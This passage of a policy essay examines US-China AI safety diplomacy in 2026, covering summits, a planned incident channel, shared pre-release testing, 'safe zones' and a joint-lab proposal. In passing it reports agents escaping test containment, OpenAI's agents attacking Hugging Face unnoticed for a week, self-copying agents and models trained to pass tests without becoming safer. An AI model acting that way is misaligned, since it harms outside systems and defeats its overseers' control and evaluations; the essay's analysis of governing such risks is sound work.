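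Abroad, the United States put more effort into its own coalition than into global talks. In late June it hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth in AI. Less than two weeks later, all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A senior adviser in the White House science office spoke there for the United States about adoption, economic growth and liberty. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

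China was also building a coalition. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Experts at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organization was more for show than for making clear commitments.

Other governments also put safety behind other priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group whose first priority was helping countries build their AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first.

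### What the leaders agreed

Official talks between the two countries about AI risk began in 2024 and became much more frequent in 2026:

- **2024:** Diplomats and experts meet in Geneva, without significant results. In November, Joe Biden and Xi affirm that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **14–15 May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two sides will set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models.
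- **25 September:** After a summit in Washington, the White House announces a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.
- **19 November:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Bessent says afterwards that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.
- **Mid-December:** The two leaders' fourth meeting of the year is due in Miami.

At the Beijing summit, the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, but they are not known to have agreed on any limit on AI development or any way to check what the other side was doing. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent considered it "of utmost importance" for America to keep its lead and thought this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk. The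 planned protocol was about people whom both governments want to stop, an easy point of agreement that the IDAIS scientists had also found in London a month earlier. The protocol's text is not known to have been published.

The September agreement went further, although the two governments described it in different terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's statement that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference is mostly a matter of vanity, but the two sides will need shared terms if they ever have to describe an emergency to each other quickly.

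The two governments also still had to decide what counted as an emergency. Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By December, both governments had committed to an official channel, but officials perhaps could not use it. It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place, apart from the leaders' own meeting.

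The public evidence for the Shenzhen agreement on military AI is mainly Bessent's description, which changed within one interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to human involvement in "any military decisions", then only in "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI security risks and wanted AI to remain under human control, which is vaguer than either of Bessent's versions.

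Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. Bessent saw no conflict between competing and keeping humans in charge of weapons, and he is right. But the timing can't have made it easier for Chinese officials to argue for sharing sensitive information with Washington.

#### Unofficial talks

In late April, in a Track 2 effort separate from IDAIS, three Americans visited Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control. They describe the trip in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Steven Kelly had worked for the FBI and the National Security Council, and Mark Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, so they could probably get a hearing in Washington. Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of AI systems. The three concluded that there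 was a basis for structured talks that would serve both countries.

They had gone to China to argue for such talks, so their conclusion is not surprising. They do not name the officials they met or report what those officials said. Still, the presidents agreed on a new round of talks within three weeks of the visit. The trip is very unlikely to have caused that agreement, because AI was already on the summit's agenda, but it suggests that people on both sides were ready to discuss the details.

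### Proposals for cooperation

#### Incident notification

A useful alert would include which model was involved, what it had done, and how to recognise and stop it. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have mistaken this for an attack by the American government. An early message explaining that a test had gone wrong could have prevented retaliation.

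The message would also have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI had an unreleased model good enough to break into a bank, and roughly how it got in. A government could also abuse the channel by blaming a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. Both problems are manageable if alerts contain only what the other side needs to protect itself, and if a government that claims an attack was an accident must still stop it and help repair the damage.

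Checking compliance would be harder, because a failed test inside a company's data centre, unlike a reactor accident, may leave no trace outside it. Each government might learn only later, from leaks or investigations, that the other had kept quiet. A government might also keep quiet because the company had not yet noticed the incident itself. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An international channel therefore depends on domestic rules requiring companies to look for and report incidents. California has such a rule, and Tanner and colleagues report that it has been working with New York on a common definition of an AI incident. Washington and Beijing would also need to agree on a definition.

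#### Shared evaluation methods

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. "Best practices" could mean anything from general advice to the tests themselves. General advice, such as how to keep an agent from reaching the internet during a test, is safe to share and would have helped OpenAI, Anthropic and the testers of Kimi K3.

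The tests themselves are more sensitive. A developer could use a large set of realistic hacking problems to train a model to hack better, and detailed results would show each country where the other was ahead. A company that knew the questions could also train a model to pass without making it safer. The two sides could limit these risks by sharing the method and a few examples and keeping the rest private.

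Yao told the Shanghai workshop that trust would come from open methods and evaluations that others can reproduce. This works well for open-weight models, because anybody can download a Chinese model and repeat the test, but Chinese testers would need an American company's permission to do the same with a closed one. Neither side could check the other's unreleased models, which are often the most capable. The American government couldn't promise that American companies would submit every model for testing, because its system is voluntary.

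#### Xue Lan's "safe zones"

Xue Lan proposed "safe zones" at the Capitol Hill meeting that would protect work on AI safety from the rivalry, so that a dispute over chips or Taiwan would not end it. The plan includes mutual recognition of standards, so a model that had passed a safety test in one country would not have to repeat it in the other.

Deciding what belongs inside the zone is difficult because safety research can also make models more useful. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into popular chatbots. An American official could reasonably worry that a method for keeping agents under control would also help China sell agents. However, Chinese companies publish much of their work, so the US would benefit too.

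Standards are the easiest part to check, because each country could retest a sample of the models the other had approved. Xue also wants the countries to monitor risks together, which would require an agreed list of warning signs and access to the same data. But no inspection could show whether a government was keeping a subject separate from its other disputes. That would become clear only in a crisis, when either side might be tempted to suspend the talks to punish the other.

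#### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make the most ambitious proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They want to merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory that both governments would fund until it was the best in the world. The laboratory would train one model and adapt a version for each country. The governments would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without computers to run it.

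They argue that AI can be copied at no cost, so the leader could end the race at any time by giving its model to the other side. A promise to share would not be credible, because a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. If both countries get their best AI from the same laboratory, neither has to trust such a promise. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals would have no reason to neglect safety.

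A rival would gain almost everything from this arrangement, including the model, the methods, the researchers' knowledge and computers. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN panel's estimate that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If the computers for running models are distributed in the same way, an equal split between the two countries would give each 45%. The US would lose two fifths of its share, and China's share would triple.

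The credibility problem also remains, because a country could take the joint model home, improve it in secret and end up ahead. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which are difficult to hide, but a small improvement might not need one. A single laboratory under two governments would also have enormous power and no competitor to expose its mistakes, a drawback Goldstein and Salib leave out when they write that peace requires only "giving up a shot at ruling the world". The idea is useful mainly for showing what it would take to remove the motive to race, because a US government that wouldn't let Britons use Fable 5 is not going to give its best model to China.

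### The sceptics and the Cold War

American sceptics can point to the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the authorities blamed bad meat. AI is at least as easy to hide. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that counting missiles is much easier than counting algorithms or working out everything an algorithm can do. The same model can also both speed up research and help to kill people, so it may not be possible to define dangerous models clearly enough to ban them.

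An agreement might also constrain America more than China. If an American company broke the rules, journalists, employees or a court would probably expose it, whereas the Chinese authorities could suppress news of a violation by a Chinese company. China could then catch up while American companies followed the rules.

Chinese sceptics have a good case too. A limit on new models that began in 2026 would preserve the United States' lead. American promises may not last beyond the next election or even the next month, as the repeated reversals on chip sales show. Inspectors who visited Chinese data centres would learn how many chips China had and where they came from, which the officials who write American export controls would like to know. Chow reports in the South China Morning Post, which Chinese officials can also read, that former American officials defended the talks to Washington as a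 way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

The reply to both sides is that the Cold War's successful agreements did not depend on trust. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they limited their long-range missiles and relied on satellites to catch cheating, and in 1987 they agreed to let inspectors visit each other's missile sites. Each government wanted, for its own sake, to avoid a nuclear war. Greminger, a former diplomat who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring rivals together. He supports a light global agreement on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and joint responses, instead of heavy regulation.

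This reply is convincing for a hotline, which is useful even between governments that lie to each other because both benefit from preventing a war neither wants. The incident channel could work for the same reason. The reply is weak for limits on what companies build, because those would require something to count. The best candidates are the chips and data centres used for training, not the models, and even counting those would become harder as developers find ways to train good models with fewer chips.

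Goldstein and Salib add that giving up missiles saved money for other things, while giving up advanced AI would also mean losing new medicines and economic growth. That is a strong argument against a complete ban, but not against narrower limits. A country could keep models for drug research and still forbid agents that copy themselves without permission.

Time is also a problem. Sullivan writes that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly anyone disagrees with it. He helped run that policy and understandably regards the result as significant. But according to the UN panel cited by Tanner and colleagues, the length of software task that AI agents can do is doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double about two or three times in a year of negotiations.
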